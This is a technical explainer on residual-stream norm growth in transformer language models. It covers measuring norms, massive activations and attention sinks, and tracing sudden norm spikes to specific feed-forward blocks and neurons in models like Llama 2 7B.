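# Residual-norm growth and anomalous token outputs in transformer language models

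## What the residual stream is and what its norm measures

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns text into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers that each add something to every vector, and uses the result to calculate how probable each possible next piece of text is. Researchers call the running sum at each position in the text the residual stream. Its norm, or length, usually grows through the model, and at a few positions it can grow more than a hundredfold within one layer. Language models also sometimes produce garbled words, characters from the wrong alphabet, or long passages unrelated to the prompt. Someone looking inside a model for the cause may well find a very large norm first and be tempted to accept it as the explanation without looking further.

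### From text to residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and an embedding table maps each token to a vector. The number of coordinates in this vector is the model's width, *d*. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

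Each layer consists of two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions. For each position, it computes weights that sum to one over that position and all earlier ones, then uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write its output as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation, a number that depends on the input. A single neuron can therefore account for a large part of what the block adds.

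Both kinds of block change the stream by the same rule, the residual update, given here in the form that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, use for the Llama family of models:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector at one position before block *i*, $F_i$ is the attention or feed-forward computation, and Norm is a rescaling step defined below. In an attention block, $F_i$ also takes in the rescaled vectors of the earlier positions. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of two blocks each, so it makes 64 such additions. At any depth, as Elhage and colleagues put it, the stream is the original embedding plus the output of every block so far. What one block adds stays there unless a later block removes it by adding a vector that points the other way.

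A pre-norm transformer rescales only the copy of the residual stream that enters each block and does not rescale the stream itself. Early transformers instead normalized the stream after each block, so it entered the next block with a controlled norm. Nothing in the pre-norm architecture limits the stream's norm in this way.

The residual norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the vector, and the root mean square (RMS) corrects it for width:

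$$\|h\| = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The correction matters when comparing models of different widths. A vector whose coordinates all equal 1 has a norm of 32 at width 1,024 and 64 at width 4,096, but its RMS is 1 in both cases.

### What normalization discards

The two common versions of the rescaling step are LayerNorm, introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016), and RMSNorm, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019). RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, omits LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean.

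$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\mathrm{RMS}(h)^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

In these formulas, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ (the gain) and $\beta$ (the bias) are learned parameter vectors, $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

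A vector of three numbers is enough to show the effect. The table leaves out gain, bias and $\varepsilon$.

| Vector | Norm | After RMSNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | 3 | (0.58, 1.15, 1.15) | (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) |
| (100, 200, 200) | 300 | (0.58, 1.15, 1.15) | (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, 2, 200) | 200 | (0.01, 0.02, 1.73) | (−0.71, −0.70, 1.41) |

The second vector points the same way as the first and is a hundred times as long, but the two are identical after normalization, so a block that receives them computes the same output for both. Zhang and Sennrich derive this from the fact that RMS(*α*x) = *α*RMS(x) for a positive factor *α*, which therefore cancels when the vector is divided by its RMS. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that the scaling step of RMSNorm is exactly a projection onto a sphere of radius √*d*, and *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm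 in Transformers' Attention* (2023) splits LayerNorm into removing the mean and then scaling to length √*d*. (With three coordinates √*d* is 1.73, the length of every output in the table.) The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid by the same amounts for every input, so the result still depends only on the input's direction or, for LayerNorm, its direction after the mean is removed.

Saying that normalization removes the norm is accurate when a vector grows evenly but misleading when only one coordinate grows, as in the third row. There, a hundredfold increase in one coordinate changes the vector's direction as well as its length, and normalization does not undo the change in direction. The large coordinate makes up nearly the whole output, and under RMSNorm the other two shrink almost to zero.

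The constant $\varepsilon$ makes the cancellation noticeably inexact only for short vectors. The code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) sets it to one millionth by default. With that value, RMSNorm maps (0.001, 0.002, 0.002) to (0.5, 1, 1), which is about 13 percent shorter than the output in the first row of the table. The difference is too small to notice for (1, 2, 2) and negligible at the large norms discussed here.

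The length of the stream vector still affects how far a later addition turns it. If a block adds (1, 0, 0) to (1, 2, 2), the vector turns by about 16 degrees, but the same addition to (100, 200, 200) turns it by less than a fifth of a degree. A norm is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the size of the vectors that later blocks add.

### From the last vector to a token

After the last block the model applies one more LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the final normalization, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each product is a single number, the token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

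$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding the same amount to all three changes nothing, while doubling them changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The software that runs the model then picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

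### Massive activations, high-norm tokens and attention sinks

Three terms for extreme values are common in this literature. They often describe the same positions in the same models and are easy to confuse.

A massive activation is a single coordinate of the residual stream that is far larger in magnitude than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest a loose criterion of a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. The largest they list for LLaMA2-7B is 2,622, against a median of 0.2.

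A high-norm token is a position whose whole vector is far longer than those of other positions at the same layer. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) sets the threshold for LLaMA2-7B at a norm of 500, but no single threshold holds for all models. The term usually refers to a position in a text rather than an entry in the vocabulary. In LLaMA2-7B, nearly any token has a high norm when it comes first, but the same token usually has an ordinary norm when it comes second.

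An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention but carries little content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* for the first few tokens of a text. They showed that Llama-2-13B works almost as well when line breaks replace the first four tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) applies the term more widely, to any small set of uninformative tokens that draws disproportionate attention.

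The first two terms describe the size of numbers in the stream and the third describes attention weights, so none of them implies the others by definition. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalization and still found attention sinks.

### Three kinds of growth

"The norm grows" can mean any of three things, and a plot that shows one of them may not show the others.

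In gradual growth over layers, the residual norm rises across much of the model's depth at most positions in the text. Each block adds a vector to the residual stream, and because these vectors do not cancel on average, the sum gets longer. A plot of the norm against layer number at ordinary positions in a single trained model shows this growth.

A sudden rise in the norm happens at one layer (occasionally two) and at a few positions. Wang and colleagues found that the first token's average norm in LLaMA2-7B rose from 3.49 before the feed-forward block in layer 2 to 932.25 after it. Averaging over all positions can hide such a rise or, if the text is short, make it look like a property of the whole text. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B cannot come from slow accumulation, since they appear after a single layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30.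 They also found that the positions vary even between closely related models, with massive activations only at the starting token in LLaMA2-13B, but at both the starting token and the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B.

Drift over the course of training is a change in the norm at a fixed layer from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) to the next, so a plot of the finished model alone cannot show it. One reason to expect drift is that a training loss computed after a normalization step does not depend on the length of the hidden state. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this on looped language models, which send the hidden state through the same layers several times. Computing the loss at every loop did not control the norm when each loss came after an RMSNorm, and the norm passed 100,000 for the most extreme tokens. Adding an explicit penalty on the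 norm, with the same RMSNorm in place, brought typical values down to between 17 and 27. These results are good evidence that the loss can leave the norm uncontrolled. They do not show how far the norm drifts in an ordinary transformer, because looped models are unusual and the figures compare separate training runs instead of following one run through time.

### Three kinds of anomaly

The outputs need the same care, because "the model produced a strange token" also covers several different events.

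In the first kind of anomaly, the prompt contains a rare token and the model responds to it wrongly, though the response may consist of common words. *Glitch Tokens* (Raemon and CronoDAS, 2023) defines glitch tokens as tokens that cause anomalous output and gives "SolidGoldMagikarp" as an example.

In the second, the prompt is ordinary and a token that rarely belongs in such a context receives far too much probability. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a case from August 2025. A misconfiguration on some of the company's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, and users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. The fault was in the software that ran the model, so one should consider that software before looking for a cause in the hidden states. One should also check that the probability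 was too high, because a token with a probability of one in a thousand will appear about once in a thousand draws even when nothing is wrong inside the model.

In the third kind, the model stops doing its task and writes whole passages of unrelated text, which may be fluent and contain no rare tokens. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies a well-known instance, in which a user asks the model to keep repeating one word and after a while it starts writing something else. Researchers have observed this in ChatGPT and in the first two generations of LLaMA. The probability of any single token may not reveal the problem, since each can be quite likely given the text just before it.

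Three kinds of growth and three kinds of anomaly make nine pairs, and evidence about one pair is weak evidence about the others. Someone who observes an odd output and an odd norm curve needs to identify the pair, and then determine whether the growth caused the output or the two merely occurred in the same model.

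## How to measure norms and what normal growth looks like

A layer's average norm can be the same whether norms rise slowly at every position or one position has an extreme norm. The measurement therefore has to keep a separate norm for each layer and position until the last step.

### Taking the measurement

The residual stream should be read just after a block has added its output and before any normalization. Llama 2 7B makes 64 such additions, which gives 65 readings counting the embedding. One reading per layer, after both blocks, is enough for a growth curve. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, read the stream this way in Pythia, a family of open-weight models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Reading after both blocks also allows comparison across designs, because Llama models run the attention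 block and then the feed-forward block, while Pythia and the older open model GPT-J run the two in parallel and have no state between them. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared all three and read each one after the whole layer.

At each reading point, one records the norm at every position, along with the largest coordinate, its index and the median magnitude. These are best computed while the model runs, to avoid storing the full vectors. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one reading per layer of Llama 2 7B (plus the embedding) gives 135,168 norms, whereas the full vectors hold about 550 million numbers. The calculation also needs 32-bit arithmetic. Many models run in 16-bit formats, and one of these, float16, cannot hold a number above 65,504. The square of 256 exceeds that limit, so a norm computed in float16 can be infinite at the positions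 of interest.

How much text to use depends on the question. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, while Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues used only ten sequences. In the smaller sample, the ratio of largest to median coordinate varied by 4 to 7 percent between sequences, so the mean was uncertain by about 2 percent. Ten sequences are enough for massive activations because their values barely depend on the input. Norms at ordinary positions may depend on it more, and someone investigating an odd output should include text like the prompt that produced it. The text must stay the same when comparing checkpoints. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) used one fixed batch of 24 sequences throughout the training of their own models, so differences in text can't explain any change in their curves.

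The first position needs its own curve because a very large norm there makes the mean depend on text length. Suppose the first position has a norm of 1,000 and every other position has a norm of 10. For the same model, the mean is then 109 in a text of ten tokens and about 11 in a text of a thousand. The median is 10 in both texts.

In some models, other positions need the same treatment. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the starting token in GPT-2 and MPT, but in LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 they also found them at punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". McClendon and colleagues saw the position change between training runs that differed only in the random seed, so they looked for the position with the largest activations in each model instead of assuming it was the first. A safe rule is to plot the norm at every position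 once, then separate any positions where it is far above the rest.

For the remaining positions, the plot should show the median, one or two upper percentiles, and the maximum at each layer, on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, growth by a constant percentage per layer appears as a straight line, and a change of rate appears as a bend. The maximum is included because percentiles can miss a single extreme position. In a text of 4,096 tokens, about 40 positions lie above the 99th percentile, so one or two high-norm tokens leave it almost unchanged.

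### Norm, RMS, largest coordinate and ratio

Published work uses at least four measures of a vector's size, and they can disagree about which of two vectors is larger. The table gives all four for three invented vectors of 4,096 coordinates.

| Coordinates | Norm | RMS | Largest coordinate | Largest divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31.25 | 2,000 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 1 |
| One of 2,000, the rest 0.2 | 2,000 | 31.25 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
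| One of 1,600, the rest 0.1 | 1,600 | 25 | 1,600 | 16,000 |

The first two vectors have the same norm and RMS, but only the second has a massive activation. From the second to the third, the norm, RMS and largest coordinate all fall by a fifth, but the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median rises by 60 percent because the median halves.

McClendon and colleagues observed this when they trained a model with 51 million parameters for 40,000 steps. The ratio at layer 5 rose throughout training to about 400. The largest coordinate peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster. Anyone who tracked only the ratio would have wrongly concluded that the massive activation was still growing in the second half of training.

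Papers also define the ratio differently. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues take the median over all positions and coordinates at a layer, while McClendon and colleagues take it over only the coordinates of the extreme position. These medians can differ, so ratios from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

The largest coordinates can supply nearly all of the norm or only a small part of it. In the 51-million-parameter model, removing the largest coordinate at the extreme position changed the RMS there by only about 5 percent, so that coordinate supplied roughly a tenth of the squared norm. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates together supplied 55 percent of the squared norm at step 16,000 and 99 percent at the end of training. A norm curve for the finished Pythia-410m at that position therefore reflects those three coordinates almost entirely.

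The norm is enough for a single model at ordinary positions, but RMS is better for comparing models of different widths. Determining whether a high norm comes from a few coordinates or from all of them requires the values of the largest coordinates themselves. The ratio is useful mainly for comparison with papers that report it, and then only when its numerator and denominator are given too.

### When a coordinate counts as massive

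Sun, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an activation counts as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and "at least or around" 1,000 times the median. This threshold works fairly well in the large models they studied because the gaps between massive activations and the rest are wide. In LLaMA2-13B, the two largest magnitudes are 1,264 and 781, and the third is 51. The threshold is harder to apply to LLaMA2-7B, where the fifth-largest magnitude is 156.9, about 785 times the median of 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues count at most four massive activations in that model, so they evidently exclude this one, but someone else could include it under the "or around" wording.

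The threshold fails on small models. In the fully trained Pythia-14M, the largest coordinate is 83 times the median, compared with 2,350 times in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 times in Pythia-12B, and its absolute value stays well below 100. Yet Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found the same pattern in the small model as in the large ones, with a few coordinates at layer 3 far above all others and in the same places from one input to the next. The ratio climbs steeply between 14 million and 1 billion parameters, levels off, and rises again beyond 6 billion, so applying the threshold strictly would give the false impression that massive activations appear only above a certain model size.

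They solve this by dropping the cutoff and following the largest coordinate, whatever its size. This makes small and large models comparable, but because every vector has a largest coordinate, the rule cannot show that a model has no massive activations.

McClendon and colleagues address this with a measure they call isolation. They sort the magnitudes at the extreme position and take the largest ratio between one magnitude and the next. A value near 1 means there is no large gap between successive magnitudes, and a high value means a large gap separates a few coordinates from the rest. Isolation in Pythia-410m began near 1 and reached about 17 by the end of training. It was still rising long after the ratio of the largest magnitude to the median had mostly settled, at around step 10,000. In their own, more briefly trained models, that ratio was high but isolation stayed low, so the models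 had large coordinates but no separate group of them. Isolation seems a better test than the 2024 threshold for whether a vector contains a few exceptional coordinates, although it comes from one research group and has no agreed cutoff.

### Growth through the layers

At ordinary positions, the norm in many models grows by a roughly constant percentage per layer. The best-known case is GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 48-layer model from 2019. Between layers 5 and 41 its norm grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, which amounts to

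$$1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$$

over those 36 layers, or a doubling roughly every 16 layers. These figures leave out the first position, which has a different curve. There the norm climbs steeply in the early layers, levels off, and drops again near the end.

Norm growth by a factor of five through the middle of a model therefore does not indicate a fault. Other models need not grow at 4.5 percent per layer. In the smallest models, GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, the norm grows faster than exponentially, so the line on a logarithmic plot bends upward. In some models from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia and GPT-J, the norm falls in the later layers.

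This table also includes per-layer growth factors for three models that Kumar and colleagues measured. They report the growth in mean norm from the first to the last of five measured layers. The per-layer factors are derived from that growth, assuming a constant rate between those two layers.

| Model | Layers compared | Total growth | Factor per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 to 41 of 48 | 4.9 | 1.045 |
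| Pythia 6.9B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 3.7 | 1.056 |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 to 24 of 28 | 3.1 | 1.058 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 8.8 | 1.095 |

The rates for GPT-J and Pythia are close to that of GPT-2 XL, and the rate for Llama is about twice as high. This comparison is rough because Kumar and colleagues measured only at the equals sign that ends short arithmetic prompts, and ordinary text might give other values. Still, growth of 4 to 10 percent per layer seems common in the middle of a model. The next section covers a separate phenomenon, in which the norm jumps several hundredfold in one layer.

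Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that before training, every block adds a vector of about the same expected length, because every block reads a normalized input. If these vectors were also at right angles to the stream, the norm would grow with the square root of the number of blocks. It would increase by a factor of about 2.9 between layers 5 and 41, and its curve would flatten on a logarithmic plot. The line for GPT-2 XL instead stays straight because the vectors that its feed-forward blocks add also get longer with depth, at about the same rate as the stream.

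### What each layer contributes

A norm curve shows how long the stream is, but not how much any layer changes it. For that, one divides the length of what a layer adds by the length of the stream that it adds to. With $h_l$ for the stream entering layer *l*, $a_l$ for the output of the attention block and $m_l$ for the output of the feed-forward block, Csordás and colleagues use three such ratios, for the whole layer, the attention block and the feed-forward block:

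$$\frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad \frac{\|a_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad \frac{\|m_l\|}{\|h_l + a_l\|}$$

The connection with growth depends on direction. If *r* is the relative contribution of a layer and *θ* the angle between the stream and what the layer adds, the norm grows by a factor *g* with

$$g^2 = 1 + 2r\cos\theta + r^2$$

For the norm to grow by 4.5 percent, a layer's contribution must be 4.5 percent of the stream's norm if it points along the stream, but about 30 percent if it is at right angles to it. If the contribution points partly backward, the norm may not grow at all. For example, a contribution of 30 percent with a cosine of −0.15 to the stream leaves the norm unchanged, although it turns the vector considerably. A flat stretch in a norm curve is therefore not evidence that the layers there are idle.

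Csordás and colleagues measured the ratios in Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The relative contribution was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially in the attention blocks, and stayed low until it rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the added vectors also changed near the middle. Much of the first half added vectors pointing partly against the stream, which shortens what is already there, while the second half added vectors pointing partly along it. Larger relative contributions in the last few layers are therefore normal in this model, and someone who finds them while investigating a strange output should first check whether they also appear on ordinary prompts.

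The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar curves. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models fit the pattern less well. Their later layers' contributions fell less, especially in the 14B version, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers contributed less than the late ones. All of these curves also come from only ten mathematics problems. The drop at the middle is best read as a description of Llama 3.1 rather than of transformers in general.

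A layer can matter to the output even when its relative contribution is small. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and found that skipping one in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but changed the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one.

A single position can distort the mean of these ratios, just as it can for the norm itself. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's norm jumps from 3.49 to 932.25, which implies a relative contribution of at least 266 at that position. In a text of 100 tokens, this position alone would add about 2.7 to the mean for that block, probably more than all the others combined. The median over positions avoids this problem.

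### Why raw norms do not transfer between models

Kumar and colleagues found that at each of the five layers they studied, the mean norm was 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama 3.1 8B. A norm that would be extreme in Llama could therefore be ordinary in Pythia. Dividing by √*d* to get the RMS doesn't reduce the gap, because all three models have a width of 4,096.

Such a gap doesn't necessarily mean the models compute different things. If you multiply the embedding table and the output of every block by ten in a pre-norm transformer with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the residual stream becomes ten times as long at every layer. Normalization removes that factor before every block and before the unembedding, so the scaled model gives practically the same probabilities for every token as the original. The absolute size of the stream is in this sense arbitrary,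 and whether a value exceeds a fixed cutoff, such as the 100 in the threshold for massive activations, depends on the scale the model happened to reach in training.

Quantities that this rescaling does not change are safer to compare. They include the growth factor between two layers, a layer's relative contribution, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median, and the norm at one position divided by the median norm at the same layer. Growth rates still differ enough between Llama and Pythia that an unusual curve is best compared with curves from ordinary text in the same model, measured at the same points.

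### Common errors

Several measurement mistakes produce norm curves that are easy to mistake for real findings. The most common is averaging over all positions when the first token's norm is large enough to dominate the mean. A quick test is to compare the curves from a short text and a long one. If the curve is lower for the longer text, the first token is probably responsible.

The special token that marks the beginning of a text can also cause measurement errors. Many tokenizers insert it automatically and many chat formats include it, so a prompt can end up with two, or with none if a script has turned off automatic insertion. Without it, the first word of the prompt takes the first position and, in a model like LLaMA2-7B, acquires a very large norm, which is easy to mistake for something odd about that word. If there are two, a script that discards only the first position leaves the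 second one in the data, and every later position is off by one. Printing the first few token IDs before running the model shows how many of these tokens the prompt contains.

The last point on the curve can be misleading because some software libraries return a list of hidden states in which only the last entry is taken after the final normalization. RMSNorm, before its gain, gives every vector of width 4,096 a length of 64, so the curves for all positions suddenly converge at that point. This can resemble the late drop in norm that occurs in models with massive activations, but that drop affects only the few positions that had very large norms.

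When texts of different lengths run in one batch, the software fills the shorter ones with a meaningless padding token, and these positions have norms too. If a text of 10 tokens shares a batch with one of 100, 90 of the 200 positions are padding, enough to distort even a median. Kumar and colleagues padded their prompts on the left, which makes the last token easy to read because it is always at the same index. But the first index then holds padding in every shorter text, so a script that treats index zero as the first token will set aside the wrong position. In GPT-2 XL, the norms at padding positions rise, level off and fall much as they do at the first token, so the mistake is hard to see on a plot. Running one text at a time avoids the problem but is slower.

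## How to trace a sudden rise to the layer that causes it

A sudden rise in a norm curve usually comes from one block, often from only a few neurons inside it, and those neurons respond to a particular direction in their input. Llama 2 7B is a good model for learning how to find the block, the neurons and the direction, because several research groups have traced the same spike in it with different methods, so readers can compare their results.

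### From the curve to one block

Subtracting the residual stream before a block from the stream after it gives exactly what that block added. Plotting the length of this difference for all 64 blocks, at the position with the spike, shows which blocks added the most. Comparing the stream's norm before and after each block is less useful because it misses a block that changes the stream's direction but not its length. Recording the stream between the two blocks of a layer separates the contribution of attention from that of the feed-forward block. Pythia and GPT-J run the two in parallel, so one has to record their outputs separately.

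In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 causes the jump in the first token's norm from 3.49 to 932.25 that Wang and colleagues measured. The block's output must therefore have an average norm between about 929 and 936. The token's earlier vector, including the information about which word it was, has less than 0.4 percent of the new norm and can change the new vector's direction by only about 0.2 degrees.

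Papers number this block differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, starting from 1, and call it block 4. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) count whole layers from 0 and place it in layer 1. To find such a block automatically, they feed the model short sequences of random tokens, average each feed-forward block's output at the first position, and look for a block whose largest coordinate is above 100 and more than ten times the median. Like the 2024 threshold for massive activations, the cutoff of 100 may need adjusting for other models.

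The normalized vector that enters the feed-forward block should also be measured, because measuring only the residual stream would miss differences that arise during normalization. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the spike in Qwen3-4B to layer 7 and found that the first token already stood out at the output of the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block. Any extra length there must come from the RMSNorm gain. The first token had more of its squared length in the coordinates with the largest gains than other tokens did, and the feed-forward block then amplified the difference.

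### Rise, plateau and fall

The largest coordinates at a spike position rise sharply in an early layer, stay almost level, and drop near the end of the model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the blocks that write the extreme values step-up blocks and the blocks that cancel them step-down blocks. The table gives their block numbers for six models. Odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks, so halving a block's number and rounding up gives its layer.

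| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block, but attention blocks take part in the cancellation in four of the six models. In Qwen3 14B, the only step-down block listed is an attention block. Someone who looks only at feed-forward blocks could therefore miss the cancellation. It can also come very late, as in Llama 3 8B, where the step-down block is number 64, the last in the model.

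Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that blocks along the plateau typically write values roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike into the same coordinates, so the spike stays in the stream. Any of these blocks could in principle subtract it. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why they do not in *Which the Eye Fears*. In three Llama-style models and one Qwen3-style model that they trained themselves, the matrices that read the stream had unusually small weights on the massive coordinates, while the matrices that write to it did not. The later blocks therefore respond weakly to the spike and do little to correct it.

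The paper's term for this, read-blindness, overstates the effect. Even in the layer where the effect was strongest in the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the attention block's value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, gave a typical massive coordinate about a third of the average squared weight. Retraining the model with value matrices that could not ignore any coordinate lowered the spike's maximum only slightly, from 2,270 to 2,120 or 2,080 depending on the method. The plateau therefore does not require low weights in the value matrices, although the other reading matrices still had them.

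Some models have more than one sudden rise. Wang and colleagues found several layers of sudden growth and several of sudden decline in Phi-3 Medium. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. When only a few layers use ordinary attention, separate spikes appear just before those layers, and the spikes merge into a plateau as more layers use ordinary attention. In a model with several rises, one should trace each rise separately because the first step-up block does not account for all of them.

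### From the block to its neurons

Llama and Qwen models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which has three weight matrices. With $\tilde h$ for the normalized input, its output is

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\right), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. It turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03. Neuron *j* has a row $g_j$ in the gate matrix, a row $u_j$ in the up matrix and a column $w_j$ in the down matrix. Its activation is

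$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot\tilde h)\,(u_j\cdot\tilde h)$$

and it adds the vector $a_j w_j$ to the stream. One can therefore rank all 11,008 neurons in the block by the length of what they write, $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$. Two neurons that write long vectors in opposite directions would both rank high without affecting the result, so it helps to compute a second number for each neuron, $a_j\,(w_j\cdot y)/\|y\|$. These numbers add up exactly to the norm of the block's output, and each is that neuron's share.

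Mao and colleagues ranked neurons using only the weights, then kept those whose column pointed in nearly the same direction as the measured output. Two neurons remained in Llama 2 7B, numbers 10411 and 7890 (counting from 0), and one of 8,192 remained in Llama 3.2 1B, number 1417. The other four models they examined had two or three each.

What a neuron writes on a real input is a more reliable guide than the size of its weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found exceptionally large entries in the down matrix of Llama 2 7B at the neurons responsible. But *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports spikes in a model without a gate matrix, where the largest down-matrix weight in the spike layers was 2.30, compared with 2.86 in the whole network. Those spikes came from a few tokens whose vectors lined up with particular rows of the up matrix.

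### The input direction that sets off the rise

Wang and colleagues find the trigger with a linear approximation, which replaces the whole layer by a single matrix. Attention becomes a matrix *A* if one considers a token that attends only to itself, which is exactly the situation of the first token. The feed-forward block is not linear even then, so they fit the matrix that best reproduces its nonlinear middle part, in the least-squares sense, and combine it with the gain and the down matrix to get *F*. The layer as a whole is then

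$$L = I + A + F + FA$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which stands for the stream carried forward unchanged. The approximation keeps the gain of each RMSNorm but leaves out the division by the RMS, so it is better suited to predicting directions than lengths.

Singular vectors identify the directions that a matrix stretches most. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, its right singular vectors, which it maps to perpendicular output directions, its left singular vectors. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches the corresponding input direction. Suppose a matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 300) and (0, 1) to (2, 0). Its leading right singular vector is (1, 0), its leading left singular vector is (0, 1), and its largest singular value is 300. The input (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.6, 180), which points almost exactly along (0, 1) even though the input did not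 point along (1, 0). Inputs with quite different directions can therefore produce nearly parallel outputs, provided each has a reasonable component along the leading right singular vector.

Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 random rows of Wikipedia text through Llama 2 7B and collected every hidden state with a norm above 500, from all layers and positions. Any two of these vectors were on average 3.1 degrees apart, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. In seven other models, the average ranged from 1.0 degrees in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 8.0 in Pythia-160M. In Llama 2 7B, the leading left singular vector of layer 2, computed from the approximating matrix *L*, was 6.05 degrees from the average direction of the high-norm tokens. The angle was 2.93 degrees for layer 31 and large for the layers in between.

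To find the input direction that triggers the rise, they fed each right singular vector of *F* to the real feed-forward block of layer 2, including its nonlinearity. Only the leading vector produced an output with a very large norm. Just before the block, tokens in the first position had a component of about 1.5 along this direction, while most of the same tokens had a much smaller component in the second position. Removing the component stopped the rise but also damaged the model's generated text, which matters when testing whether a norm rise caused a wrong output (covered in a later section).

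### How a late layer cancels the spike

Singular values are never negative and say nothing about whether the output opposes the input, so they cannot by themselves identify a cancellation. Wang and colleagues therefore use eigenvectors for the fall. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the multiple is its eigenvalue. If one writes the layer as *L* = *I* + *R*, where *R* is everything the layer adds, then a high-norm vector *x* disappears when

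$$x + Rx \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Rx \approx -x$$

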